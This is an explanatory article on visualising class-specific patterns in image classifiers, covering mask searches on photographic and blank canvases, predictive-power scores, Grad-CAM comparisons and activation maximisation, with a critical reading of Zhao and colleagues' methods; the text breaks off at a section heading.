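# Class-specific visual patterns in image classifiers: what optimisation on blank, noise and photographic canvases shows

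## Image classifiers and the idea of a canvas

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat", "ship" or "padlock". Most modern classifiers are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants, called weights, come from training on labelled photographs. No programmer writes down what a ship looks like, so it is not obvious what in a picture makes the network output "ship". One way to find out is to choose a starting image, called the canvas, and have a computer search for a pattern on it that makes the network output a chosen class. The canvas may be a photograph, a blank image or random noise. The resulting patterns are easy to see but much harder to interpret. *What Do Deep Nets Learn?* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2021) compared the patterns obtained from photographs with those obtained from plain white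 images.

### From pixels to probabilities

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels reaches the network as 3,072 numbers: a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. From these the network computes one raw score per class, the logit. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, write $S_c(I)$ for the score of class $c$ on image $I$. Logits can be any size, positive or negative. A last step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities:

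$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

Each $P_c$ lies between 0 and 1, and they sum to 1. The network reports the class with the largest probability.

Suppose a network has only three classes, and its logits for some picture are 4 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for "ship". The softmax gives "cat" a probability of about 72%. If a change to the picture lowers the "dog" logit to 0 and leaves the other two the same, the probability of "cat" rises to about 96%, even though its logit is still 4. Simonyan and colleagues therefore distinguish raising a class's logit from raising its probability, which a search can do just by lowering the logits of other classes.

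All the searches described here depend on gradients. During training, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the network's error. Continuing this calculation back to the input, with the weights fixed, gives the rate at which a logit changes with each pixel value. These rates form the gradient with respect to the input, or input gradient. For a 32 by 32 colour image, it has 3,072 entries, three for each pixel.

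If the logit were a plain weighted sum of the pixel values, the input gradient would simply be the weights, and it would be the same for every picture. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum overall, but close to any particular image $I_0$ it behaves approximately like one:

$$S_c(I) \approx S_c(I_0) + g^{\top}(I - I_0), \qquad g = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

A large entry in $g$ marks a pixel where a small change would move the logit a lot. This does not mean that the pixel's current value favours the class. The approximation becomes inaccurate further from $I_0$, so search methods take a small step, recompute the gradient and step again. Gradient ascent moves the pixel values along $g$ in this way to increase the logit.

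### Convolution, ResNet-50 and two datasets

Most of the networks in this literature are convolutional. Their basic part is the filter, a small grid of weights. As Qin, Yu and colleagues (2018) explain in *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World*, the network multiplies the filter's weights by the values in one small region of the picture, adds up the products, and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative. It repeats this with the same filter in every other region, which produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responded at each place. *Exposing Computer Generated Images by Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) gives the example of a filter specialised in circles, which responds to circles wherever they occur in the image.

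Later layers apply further filters to the feature maps of earlier ones. Pooling layers between them may shrink the maps, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two block. Each position in a late feature map therefore depends on a wide region of the original picture. Qin and colleagues report that the first layer typically responds to edges and coloured blobs, and deeper layers to general shapes and parts of objects.

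*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, the network used in most of Zhao and colleagues' experiments. It has fifty layers with weights: an initial convolutional layer, sixteen blocks of three convolutional layers each, and a final layer that produces the logits. Its distinguishing feature is the shortcut connection, which adds a block's input $x$ to the output of the block's layers, $\mathcal{F}(x)$. The block therefore computes $\mathcal{F}(x) + x$, and its layers only have to learn a correction to $x$. He and colleagues introduced shortcuts because very deep networks were hard to train without them.

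How ResNet-50 ends bears directly on the question of location. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has shrunk by the last block to a grid of 7 by 7 positions, with 2,048 feature maps. The network averages each map over its 49 positions, and the final layer forms every logit as a weighted sum of the 2,048 averages. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, write out the consequence for networks of this type. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of feature map $k$ at position $(i,j)$, let $w^c_k$ be its weight for class $c$, and let $Z$ be the number of positions. Leaving aside a constant,

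$$S_c = \sum_k w^c_k \, \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

The right-hand side is the average of the evidence for class $c$ across positions. The final layer uses the same weights at every position. Position can still affect the result through the earlier layers, since each of the 49 values draws on a large part of the picture and may depend on how things are arranged within it.

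Zhao and colleagues ran their searches on networks for two standard collections of photographs. One is CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. It has 60,000 colour images in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, which is enough to show a ship's outline but little detail. The training set has 50,000 images, and the test set has 10,000, with 1,000 test images from each class.

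"ImageNet" can refer to two datasets. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, distinguish the full collection, with about 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories, from the subset that most researchers mean, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images. The subset, which is the relevant one here, also has 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Its organisers have never released the test labels, so published accuracies generally refer to the validation images.

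ImageNet pictures vary in size, and researchers usually crop them to 224 by 224 pixels. The difference in resolution between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet affects what a pattern can look like. A pattern covering 5% of the picture has about 51 pixels on CIFAR-10 and about 2,500 on ImageNet.

### Explaining one prediction and describing a class

Asking why a classifier labelled a particular photograph "cat" is different from asking what it responds to as "cat" in general.

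Grad-CAM, the method of Selvaraju and colleagues, answers the question about the particular photograph. It produces a heat map over the picture for a given class. The method takes the gradient of the class's logit $y^c$ with respect to the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, and averages that gradient over positions to get one importance weight per map:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

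It then adds up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and sets negative totals to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

What remains is a coarse grid showing where in the picture the evidence in favour of the class lies. For a photograph with a cat and a dog in it, the map for "cat" should light up over the cat and the map for "dog" over the dog. Zhao and colleagues call such heat maps attention maps. (The name has nothing to do with the attention layers of language models.)

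A heat map applies only to the photograph it was computed for. If the map for a picture of a ship is brightest over the funnel, then the funnel contributed to the "ship" logit in that picture, with that sea and sky around it. The map doesn't show whether the same funnel would make the network output "ship" if it were placed in the middle of a photograph of a frog.

For the general question, researchers look for something that represents the class without being tied to one input. Simonyan and colleagues generate an artificial image with a high class score, and they explicitly distinguish it from the image-specific maps they also compute. Zhao and colleagues make the same distinction with the terms "sample-wise" and "class-wise", and they classify their own patterns as class-wise. This classification needs justification because many of their patterns consist of pixels from a single photograph.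 They argue that the search selects those pixels for their effect across many other pictures, and so depends on how the network has learned the entire class. Whether that is enough to make a pattern independent of its source photograph is an important question.

### Two ways of using a canvas

The canvas is the image that a class pattern comes from or that the search builds it on. The target class is the one whose pattern the researcher wants, and images of other classes are nontarget images.

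One way to use a canvas is to search for which of its pixels to keep, without changing their values. A mask records the selection as a grid of values from 0 to 1, which set how much of each canvas pixel replaces the pixel beneath it when the canvas lies over another picture. The pixels the finished mask keeps are the class pattern. Zhao and colleagues look for a small set of pixels that, when pasted onto nontarget images, makes the network classify them as the target class. They use both photographs and an all-white image as canvases.

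The other way is to change the pixel values themselves. This method, called activation maximisation, starts from an image with nothing in it and follows the input gradient until the class logit is high. Simonyan and colleagues start from an image of zeros. Qin and colleagues describe the version that starts from random pixel values (a noise start).

The two kinds of search differ in what they can produce. For example, if a mask search for the class "tabby cat" on a photograph of a tabby returns a patch of striped fur, the stripes were already in the photograph. The search selected them over other available pixels, which is informative, but it could not have created them. On a white canvas, every pixel the mask keeps is white, so the search can vary only where the white goes. If stripes emerge from a noise start, the optimisation created them, guided by both the network's gradient and any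 constraints the researcher added to keep the image tidy.

So the meaning of a pattern's colour or fine texture depends on whether the search could set it or the canvas supplied it.

### Adversarial perturbations and backdoor triggers

Not everything that makes a network report "ship" has to resemble a ship. Work on attacks against classifiers supplies two well-known examples.

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image's pixel values, usually too small for a person to notice, that makes the network misclassify the image. Attackers can compute one with the same input gradients used in activation maximisation. Most perturbations are specific to one image, but a universal adversarial perturbation is a single set of small pixel changes that works when added to most images. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of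 Standards and Technology, mentions altered inputs that led classifiers to misclassify stop signs as speed limit signs. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly computes perturbations that work against the current network and trains it on the perturbed images with their correct labels.

A backdoor trigger is a pattern that an attacker plants through the training data. For example, the attacker adds a small checkerboard to the corner of some training images and labels those images "airplane". The trained network then classifies clean images normally, but classifies an image as "airplane" whenever the checkerboard appears.

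If a pattern makes a network classify images of frogs as ships, the network is sensitive to that pattern, but showing that the pattern depicts anything about ships takes further evidence. Backdoors are also useful for testing search methods, because the researcher already knows the planted trigger and can check whether a method recovers it.

### Three questions about the patterns

A pattern produced in a canvas experiment might contain shape or texture, or it might consist of scattered pixels that work for the same obscure reasons as an adversarial perturbation. Researchers in this field use "shape" to mean outlines and the arrangement of parts, and "texture" to mean local surface detail such as fur or wood grain. Zhao and colleagues also count colour as texture. Looking at a pattern is not enough to tell which features it shows, partly because a person who knows that the target class is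 "ship" will tend to find a ship in it, and partly because the canvas and the search method limit what could have appeared.

Similar patterns from searches on different canvases suggest that the network has learned a consistent feature for the class, but this evidence is weaker when the canvases themselves have something in common. Two confidently recognised photographs of analog clocks both contain a clock face, so patterns from both may show a clock face whatever the network has learned. Agreement between a clock photograph and a white canvas would be stronger evidence. Even then, both searches use the same network and favour small patterns, which could contribute to the similarity, and the comparison still needs a criterion for how similar the patterns must be.

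When patterns for one class appear in different parts of the image, the network may be detecting evidence for that class at several locations. The design of a convolutional network makes this plausible before anyone runs a search, since the same filters operate everywhere and ResNet-50 averages over positions at the end. It is harder to tell what the patterns add, because a pattern can appear on the left either because the network responds to that feature there or because the useful pixels of that particular canvas happened to be on the left. To separate these possibilities, an experimenter would have to move the same pattern around and measure how the prediction changes.

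## How a mask search finds and scores a class pattern

Mask searches began as a way of explaining single predictions. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) looked for the part of a photograph that a classifier relies on most by deleting parts of it and measuring how the class score changed. A photograph has too many possible regions to try one by one, so they searched with gradient descent, which required describing the region with numbers that can change gradually. In their mask, 1 keeps a pixel and 0 replaces it with filler (a constant colour, random noise or a blurred version of the picture).

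They set the task up in two forms. In the deletion game, the aim is to find the smallest deletion that makes the score collapse. In the preservation game, it is to find the smallest part of the picture that keeps the score up:

$$m^* = \arg\min_{m} \; \lambda \|m\|_1 - f_c(\Phi(x_0; m))$$

Here $x_0$ is the photograph, $\Phi(x_0; m)$ is the photograph after masking, $f_c$ is the network's score for class $c$, and $\|m\|_1$, the L1 norm, is the sum of the mask values. The constant $\lambda$ sets the penalty for keeping more of the picture. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that the continuous mask and the L1 norm stand in for a yes-or-no mask and a count of the pixels it keeps. A count changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't optimise it directly.

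Fong and Vedaldi's preservation game finds the pixels that keep the network classifying a photograph of a tench (a freshwater fish and one of ImageNet's classes) as a tench. Zhao and colleagues adapted this method to find which pixels of the tench photograph would make the network classify a teapot as a tench. Their search fills the area around the kept pixels with a photograph from another class, and a single mask has to work on a large number of such photographs.

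An optimised mask can lower the class score by triggering odd responses in the network instead of removing the object. In Fong and Vedaldi's first searches, one such mask had structured swirls along the rim of a cup, and another put sharp artificial marks in the sky when it should have deleted a pole. To prevent this, they added a penalty on rough masks, shifted the mask randomly by a few pixels during the search, and optimised a coarse mask of 28 by 28 values that they then enlarged. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) still lists such artefacts as a limitation of the method, along with the need to choose the penalty weights by hand.

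The basic search of Zhao and colleagues has none of these three safeguards. On ImageNet, its mask has 50,176 separate values, compared with 784 for Fong and Vedaldi. The search is instead protected by its use of many background photographs, because a mask that exploits a quirk of one photograph gains very little on the others. This does not protect against quirks that work on most photographs, and universal adversarial perturbations show that networks have those too.

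### The search, step by step

The search needs a trained network, a canvas $x_c$, a target class $y$ and a set of nontarget images. In most experiments, Zhao and colleagues take the nontarget images from a random 20% of the test set. On CIFAR-10, this sample contains 2,000 images, about 1,800 of which belong to the nine nontarget classes. The network's weights and the canvas stay fixed throughout.

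The mask has one value per pixel, which applies to red, green and blue alike, and every value starts at 0.5. The algorithm then goes through the nontarget images in batches of four. It mixes each image $x_n$ with the canvas:

$$\tilde{x} = m * x_c + (1 - m) * x_n$$

The asterisk means multiplication pixel by pixel. At the start, every mixed image is an even blend of two photographs, like a double exposure.

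Next, the algorithm computes the loss, the number that the search tries to make small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{4} \Big\{ -\log f_y\big(\tilde{x}^{(j)}\big) + \frac{\alpha}{n} \|m\|_1 \Big\}$$

Here, $f_y$ is the softmax probability of the target class. The first term is about 4.6 when that probability is 1%, about 0.7 when it is 50%, and 0 when it is 100%. Because $n$ is the number of mask values, the second term is $\alpha$ times the average mask value. Zhao and colleagues keep $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.3, adjusting it around 0.2 to get the most predictive pattern. At 0.2, keeping the whole canvas makes the second term 0.2, which equals the first term when the target probability is 82%. So the penalty hardly matters while the network still classifies the mixed image as a frog, and starts to matter once the target class is clearly the most probable.

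Backpropagation then gives the derivative of the loss with respect to every mask value, and the algorithm updates the mask:

$$m \leftarrow m - 0.02 \cdot \mathrm{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial m}\right)$$

Each update moves every value up or down by 0.02, regardless of the size of its derivative. The algorithm then clips any value outside the range from 0 to 1. Five passes through 1,800 images in batches of four give a CIFAR-10 mask about 2,250 updates. A fifth of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would give about 12,500.

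At the end, the algorithm changes mask values above a threshold $\gamma$ to 1 and those below it to 0. $\gamma$ is set so that the chosen share of pixels remains, usually 5% (about 51 of the 1,024 pixels on CIFAR-10). Some canvases give more predictive patterns than others, so Zhao and colleagues suggest running the search on $N = 5$ canvases to help find the most predictive pattern.

Zhao and colleagues describe the update rule inconsistently. They say in the text that they use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which each step is proportional to the derivative, but their written algorithm uses only the derivative's sign. The difference is large with these settings. For a batch of four CIFAR-10 images and $\alpha = 0.2$, the penalty adds about 0.0008 to each derivative. With plain gradient descent at a step size of 0.02, the penalty alone would lower a mask value by only about 0.035 over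 the entire search. With the sign rule, the same penalty can take a mask value from 0.5 to 0 in 25 updates if the pixel makes no difference to the class. This step size therefore makes much more sense with the sign rule, which is the version to follow when repeating the experiment.

### What moves a single mask value

The derivative is worth working out, because it settles what makes the search choose one pixel over another. Take pixel $i$ and colour channel $k$, and write $c_{ik}$ for the canvas value and $b_{ik}$ for the value in the background photograph. The mixed value is $m_i c_{ik} + (1 - m_i) b_{ik}$, so it changes at the rate $c_{ik} - b_{ik}$ as $m_i$ rises. Let $g_{ik}$ be the derivative of $\log f_y$ with respect to the mixed pixel value. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss for one image is

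$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial m_i} = -\sum_{k} g_{ik}\,(c_{ik} - b_{ik}) + \frac{\alpha}{n}$$

With a batch of four images, the algorithm adds the four derivatives before taking the sign. The mask value goes up only if the sum is greater than $\alpha / n$, about 0.0002 on CIFAR-10.

Fong and Vedaldi derive a simpler version of this formula for the case where multiplying the photograph by the mask turns deleted pixels black. When the mask is all ones, the derivative of the score with respect to the mask is the input gradient times the pixel value. Zhao and colleagues replace deleted pixels with those of another photograph, so the gradient is multiplied by the difference between the two photographs' pixel values instead.

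A made-up example with four grey pixels shows how the terms combine. All four mask values start at 0.5, there is one background image, and pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| Pixel | Canvas value | Background value | $g$ | $g \times$ (canvas − background) | Derivative of loss | New mask value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | +0.05 | +0.035 | −0.0348 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.05 | −0.035 | +0.0352 | 0.48 |
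| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | +0.05 | 0 | +0.0002 | 0.48 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.02 | +0.014 | −0.0138 | 0.52 |

At pixel A, the target class would gain from a brighter value and the canvas is brighter than the background, so the mask value rises. At B, the canvas is also brighter, but the class would gain from a darker value, so the mask value falls. Pixel C has the same gradient as A, but the canvas and background have the same value there, so swapping them changes nothing and only the small penalty moves the mask value. At D, the class would gain from a darker value and the canvas is darker than the background, so the mask value rises. It rises by the same amount as at A, even though A has two and a half times the effect.

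The mask therefore selects canvas pixels by how the prediction changes when they replace what usually appears in the same place in nontarget photographs, not by how typical they are of the class. On a white canvas, the difference $c - b$ is never negative, so the mask values rise wherever brightening the background raises the target-class prediction enough.

The term $g$ contains another complication. Since the softmax divides by the scores of all classes, the gradient of the log probability works out to

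$$\nabla \log P_y = \sum_{k \neq y} P_k \,(\nabla S_y - \nabla S_k)$$

where $k$ now runs over the other classes. A canvas pixel can therefore earn its place by raising the target's logit or by lowering a rival's. A patch that covers a frog's eye may help "ship" simply because the eye was evidence for "frog". Using many backgrounds weakens this effect, as the rivals and their positions change from picture to picture, but it can't remove it entirely. Photographers tend to put the subject near the middle, so covering the middle will often weaken a rival whatever the covering pixels show. The formula also shows why the penalty takes over late in the search. As $P_y$ approaches 1, all the other $P_k$ shrink towards 0, the gradient shrinks with them, and pixels whose contribution is no longer needed drift down.

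A mask value needs only 25 net steps in one direction to get from 0.5 to either limit. If a pixel helps on nearly every background, or hurts on nearly every one, its mask value will reach a limit almost at once and stay there. The value for a pixel that helps on some backgrounds and hurts on others will move back and forth, and its final value will depend partly on which batches came last.

The search optimises a different kind of pattern from the one Zhao and colleagues then test. During the search, the network receives soft blends, in which a canvas pixel may be 60% opaque and many faint pixels may each contribute a little. The final threshold removes the faint pixels and makes the rest fully opaque, but the procedure never optimises the resulting pattern. The threshold also cannot separate pixels with equal mask values. Steps of 0.02 from a start of 0.5 allow only 51 different values,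 so many of the 1,024 pixels must share one. If 80 pixels have a mask value of exactly 1, no threshold can keep only the best 51 pixels, and the published algorithm has no rule for choosing among them.

A successor to Fong and Vedaldi's method avoids part of this. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), it fixes the mask's area in advance and searches for the best mask of that area, which also removes the sensitivity to the penalty weight. Zhao and colleagues also fix the area, but only after a search that uses a penalty.

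### Predictive power

To score a pattern, Zhao and colleagues paste it onto nontarget test images, always at its original position, and count how often the network then reports the target class. They divide this rate by the network's ordinary accuracy on real images of the target class:

$$\text{predictive power} = \frac{\text{share of nontarget images converted to the target class}}{\text{accuracy on real target images}}$$

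If a pattern makes the network classify 57% of nontarget images as "ship", and the network correctly classifies 96.8% of real ships, the pattern's predictive power is 0.57 / 0.968, or about 0.59.

The table gives their mean results for ResNet-50 over all ten CIFAR-10 classes and 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. The canvases are confidently recognised photographs of the target class. The conversion rates come from multiplying each class's predictive power by its accuracy, which undoes the division, and then averaging over the classes.

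| Pattern size | CIFAR-10 predictive power | CIFAR-10 conversion rate | ImageNet predictive power | ImageNet conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.028 | 0.03 | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| 2% | 0.113 | 0.11 | 0.056 | 0.04 |
| 3% | 0.258 | 0.24 | 0.322 | 0.23 |
| 5% | 0.591 | 0.56 | 0.701 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.875 | 0.83 | 0.936 | 0.65 |

Patterns covering 1% of the image have almost no effect on these normally trained networks, but the effect grows quickly with pattern size. A 51-pixel pattern changes the prediction to one particular class on more than half of the CIFAR-10 images from other classes. The ImageNet result is more striking in one respect, since the network predicts the intended class half the time even though there are 999 other classes. Whatever the patterns depict, the search finds pixels that the networks respond to strongly in unrelated pictures.

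At a pattern size of 5%, predictive power varies considerably between classes. On CIFAR-10, it is highest for "airplane", at 0.745, and lowest for "frog", at 0.383. On ImageNet, "spaghetti squash" scores 0.159 at 5% and 0.671 at 10%. Larger patterns usually score higher, but for "leopard", "lifeboat" and "sax" the 10% pattern scores lower than the 5% one.

### Why the ratio can pass 1

The ImageNet class "chain" has a predictive power of 2.654 at the 10% size. The score can exceed 1 because it divides the pattern's success rate by the network's accuracy on real photographs of the class. The pattern makes the network classify about 69% of other photographs as "chain", but the network recognises only 26% of real photographs of chains, and 0.69 divided by 0.26 is about 2.65. Ten other ImageNet classes also score above 1 at this size, including "cradle" (1.925), "backpack" (1.841) and "loupe"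 (1.717). The network's accuracy on real images is 70% or less for all eleven classes.

The ratio can exceed 1, meaning that a pasted pattern works more often than real photographs of the class, because its numerator and denominator describe different sets of pictures. The chain pattern comes from a chain that the network recognised with great confidence, and the search optimised which parts of it to show. The test photographs include whatever chains happen to be in the dataset, such as a thin one around somebody's neck.

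However, the division distorts comparisons between datasets. Zhao and colleagues conclude from the mean ratios that patterns of the same size are more predictive on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. But at 5% and 10%, the conversion rates are lower on ImageNet (0.50 and 0.65) than on CIFAR-10 (0.56 and 0.83). The ImageNet ratios are higher because the network is less accurate on ImageNet. Without the eleven classes whose ratios exceed 1, the ImageNet mean at 10% drops from 0.936 to about 0.76.

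Low accuracies are also the least precisely estimated, relative to their size. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so an accuracy of 26% means 13 correct answers. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 16% to 40%, so the predictive power for "chain" could be between about 1.7 and 4.3 even if the conversion rate were exact. This source of error is negligible for CIFAR-10, which has 1,000 test images per class. For ImageNet, the plain conversion rate would have been the better number to report.

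### How far to trust the averages

Zhao and colleagues give the mean for 5% patterns on ImageNet variously as 0.701, 0.685 and 0.623. The 0.701 comes from their class-by-class results and the 0.623 from a comparison of search methods. The corresponding CIFAR-10 means are much closer, at 0.591 and 0.609. They don't explain the differences. Retuned values of $\alpha$ or different choices of test images could account for them, but a gap of nearly 0.08 between two measurements of the same thing means that small differences between methods on ImageNet carry little weight. (A misprint makes matters slightly more confusing: the class-by-class list has 0.050 for "vending machine" at 5%, but the mean comes out at 0.701 only if this value is 0.500.)

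The reported scores are also the best of several attempts. For eight classes in the class-by-class results, five from CIFAR-10 and three from ImageNet, Zhao and colleagues publish the score for each of the five canvases they tried, and the score in the main list is always the highest of the five. For the five CIFAR-10 classes, the best canvases average 0.62, while the average across all canvases is 0.49. The 0.591 figure is therefore an estimate of what the method achieves with five tries per class, and a single search on one confidently classified photograph will typically do worse. Choosing the best canvas is still reasonable if the aim is to find a strong pattern.

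Another worry is overfitting. If the search and the scoring used the same nontarget images, a pattern might score well only because the search had fitted it to them. Zhao and colleagues say in their main text that they scored patterns on the 80% of test images that the search hadn't used, but in the appendix with the class-by-class results they say they used all test images. For the canvas-by-canvas scores they again describe a held-out test, yet these scores match the class-by-class ones to three decimal places. That would be very odd if they came from different images, so one of the descriptions is probably wrong.

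Whether the scoring included the search images matters little. Even if the pattern converted all of them, the mean CIFAR-10 conversion rate of 0.56 would require a rate of 0.45 on the unused 80%, which is still high. Zhao and colleagues also varied the share of the test set used in the search from 20% to 100%. The patterns for "airplane" and "deer" changed little, and 20% was enough to find highly predictive ones. If a mask depended on the peculiarities of its search images, adding more images should have changed it noticeably.

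### Does 60% conversion mean 60% of the knowledge?

Zhao and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 pattern with a predictive power of 0.59 as one that can "represent 59% of the original accuracy on the target class". The measure doesn't show that the pattern contains 59% of what the network has learned about the class.

One reason not to read predictive power as a share of the network's knowledge of a class is that the scores can sum to more than 1. The five photographs of airplanes that the network classified confidently produced five patterns, with predictive powers of 0.473, 0.651, 0.745, 0.729 and 0.392, which sum to 2.99. If these were shares, the patterns would have to overlap heavily, and the score doesn't measure overlap.

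The score also depends only on which class has the highest probability. A frog image classified as a ship with a probability of 35%, because every other class is less likely, counts as much as one classified as a ship with 99%. If a pattern pushes every image almost to the boundary but converts none, a slightly stronger pattern will convert them all. This probably contributes to the steep rise between 2% and 10%, and it also means that doubling the score doesn't imply doubling the evidence.

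Conversion measures whether a pattern is sufficient in a particular kind of collage, but the network may recognise real images differently. It might recognise most ships from a combination of hull, water and horizon, none of which is enough alone, but also respond to a high-contrast patch that is. The mask search would favour the patch because it is enough on its own. A universal adversarial perturbation can convert 98% of CIFAR-10 images, but few people would say it captures 98% of what the network has learned about a class.

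A pattern can be informative about the network and still show something other than the object. For the class "chocolate sauce", Fong and Vedaldi's mask singled out a spoon on a plate instead of the jar full of sauce. They confirmed by hand that blurring the spoon lowered the score more than blurring the jar. Their explanation is that the training photographs for this class contain more spoons than jars. If a mask search returned a spoon for "chocolate sauce", the pattern could have high predictive power and would reveal something true about the network, but it would show what the network had learned about spoons.

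The conversion rate shows that the pattern's effect carries over to photographs other than the canvas. Measuring how much of the class the pattern captures would require other tests, such as removing the corresponding features from photographs of ships and checking how often the network still recognises the ships.

### Penalising scattered pixels

Nothing in the basic loss favours connected regions, so the patterns tend to contain isolated pixels along with larger pieces. To see how much these matter, Zhao and colleagues tried a variant with the penalty on rough masks that Fong and Vedaldi had used, called total variation:

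$$\mathcal{L} = -\log f_y(\tilde{x}) + \frac{\alpha}{n}\|m\|_1 + \frac{\beta}{n}\|\nabla m\|_2^2$$

Here $\nabla m$ stands for the differences between neighbouring mask values, so the new term is large when the mask switches often between 0 and 1. Forty-nine isolated pixels with a value of 1, each surrounded by zeros, produce 196 such switches, four per pixel, while the same pixels arranged in a 7 by 7 square produce 28.

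The patterns became smoother, but Zhao and colleagues report that their main parts stayed similar. The mean predictive power at 5% changed as follows:

| Search | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| No total-variation penalty | 0.609 | 0.623 |
| $\beta = 0.2$ | 0.580 | 0.597 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 0.302 | 0.272 |

The mild penalty barely reduces predictive power, and on ImageNet the reduction is well within the unexplained differences between the means Zhao and colleagues report. This is good evidence that the patterns don't depend on every stray pixel. The strong penalty removes at least half of the predictive power. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the penalty removing background noise that was helping to predict the class.

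Their explanation is plausible but awkward for anyone who wants to read the patterns as pictures of objects, because it implies that the parts that look like nothing contribute a lot to the prediction. *Explaining by Removing* describes total variation as one of Fong and Vedaldi's means of preventing adversarial solutions, so the lost predictive power may be the part they would have distrusted. But a line of 49 pixels, one pixel wide, has about 100 switches along its edges, more than three times as many as the square. A strong penalty therefore discourages thin outlines as well as noise, and some of the drop may come from losing the outline of a wing or an antler. Comparing the averages can't separate these two causes, but one could test them by deleting only the isolated pixels from the unsmoothed patterns and scoring what remains.

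### Comparison with Grad-CAM

A mask search takes thousands of gradient computations, whereas Grad-CAM needs only one to find the important part of a photograph that the model classifies confidently. Zhao and colleagues therefore tested whether Grad-CAM would work as well. For each of the 50 ImageNet classes, they computed a Grad-CAM heat map of the canvas, cut out the 10% of the canvas with the highest heat-map values, and pasted it onto all the nontarget test images. The mean predictive power of these cutouts was low, while mask-search patterns of the same size average 0.936.

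Zhao and colleagues rightly admit that the comparison is somewhat unfair. Grad-CAM never checks whether the region it marks works in other pictures, whereas the mask search optimises for nearly that. Grad-CAM is also coarse. On ResNet-50's final 7 by 7 grid, a tenth of the picture covers only about five positions, so the cut-out is likely to be one or two solid patches, while the mask search can pick some 5,000 separate pixels from anywhere on the canvas. Grad-CAM's low score shows that a region can matter in its own photograph and still fail to carry the class into others, which supports their distinction between explaining a sample and describing a class. It doesn't mean that Grad-CAM marked the wrong region.

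Zhao and colleagues also pasted the mask-search pattern for "tench" onto several photographs and computed Grad-CAM heat maps before and after. The bright area moved to the pattern, specifically to the parts with clear shapes. They take this as confirmation that the patterns are universal and carry consistent information.

The heat map's shift from the teapot to the pattern was mostly to be expected. If pasting a pattern onto a teapot makes the network classify the image as "tench", the evidence for "tench" must come mainly from the pattern, because the teapot supplied very little of it before. The map's location within the pattern is more informative. It is concentrated on visible shapes, whereas one might expect a more diffuse map if the classification depended mainly on scattered pixels. This is only weak evidence against the scattered-pixel explanation, because the map is too coarse to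 separate a shape from stray pixels right beside it, and Zhao and colleagues illustrate the shift with a single class.

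## Building a class image from a blank or noise start

Activation maximisation, which sets pixel values instead of selecting them from a canvas, dates from 2009. Erhan and others introduced it for networks trained without labels, and Simonyan and colleagues applied it to ImageNet classifiers. They look for the image that solves

$$I^* = \arg\max_I \; S_c(I) - \lambda \|I\|_2^2$$

Here $S_c(I)$ is the logit of the target class, $\|I\|_2^2$ is the sum of the squared pixel values, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for strong contrast. With a step size $\epsilon$, each step of the gradient ascent is

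$$I \leftarrow I + \epsilon\,\big(\nabla S_c(I) - 2\lambda I\big)$$

Simonyan and colleagues start the search from an image of all zeros. They had subtracted the average training image from their data, so the zeros stand for that average, a featureless blur of 1.2 million photographs, rather than for black. They add the average back at the end.

The search stops when the bracket in the update rule is zero, that is, when $\nabla S_c(I^*) = 2\lambda I^*$. The finished image is then a scaled copy of its own input gradient, so if the gradient is speckled, the image will be too. The penalty keeps the contrast down but doesn't favour smooth images over speckled ones, since shuffling an image's pixels leaves the sum of squares the same.

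### Raising the logit or the probability

Simonyan and colleagues maximise the logit so that the search can't succeed just by suppressing other classes. When they maximised the probability instead, the images were less visually distinct. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, prefer to maximise the softmax probability or its logarithm, because this rewards only what sets the target class apart. An image that maximises the logit for "hartebeest" is likely to raise the logit for "impala" as well, perhaps even more, because the two antelopes look alike.

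Suppose that curved horns raise the logits for "hartebeest" and "impala" equally. The horns count fully towards the hartebeest logit, but in the gradient of the log probability their effects on these two classes cancel out. An image that maximises the logit therefore shows everything the network uses as evidence for a hartebeest, while one that maximises the probability emphasises what distinguishes a hartebeest from the classes most easily confused with it. The mask search of Zhao and colleagues uses the log probability, so their patterns may differ from typical class images because of the objective rather than the canvas.

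### Why plain ascent produces static

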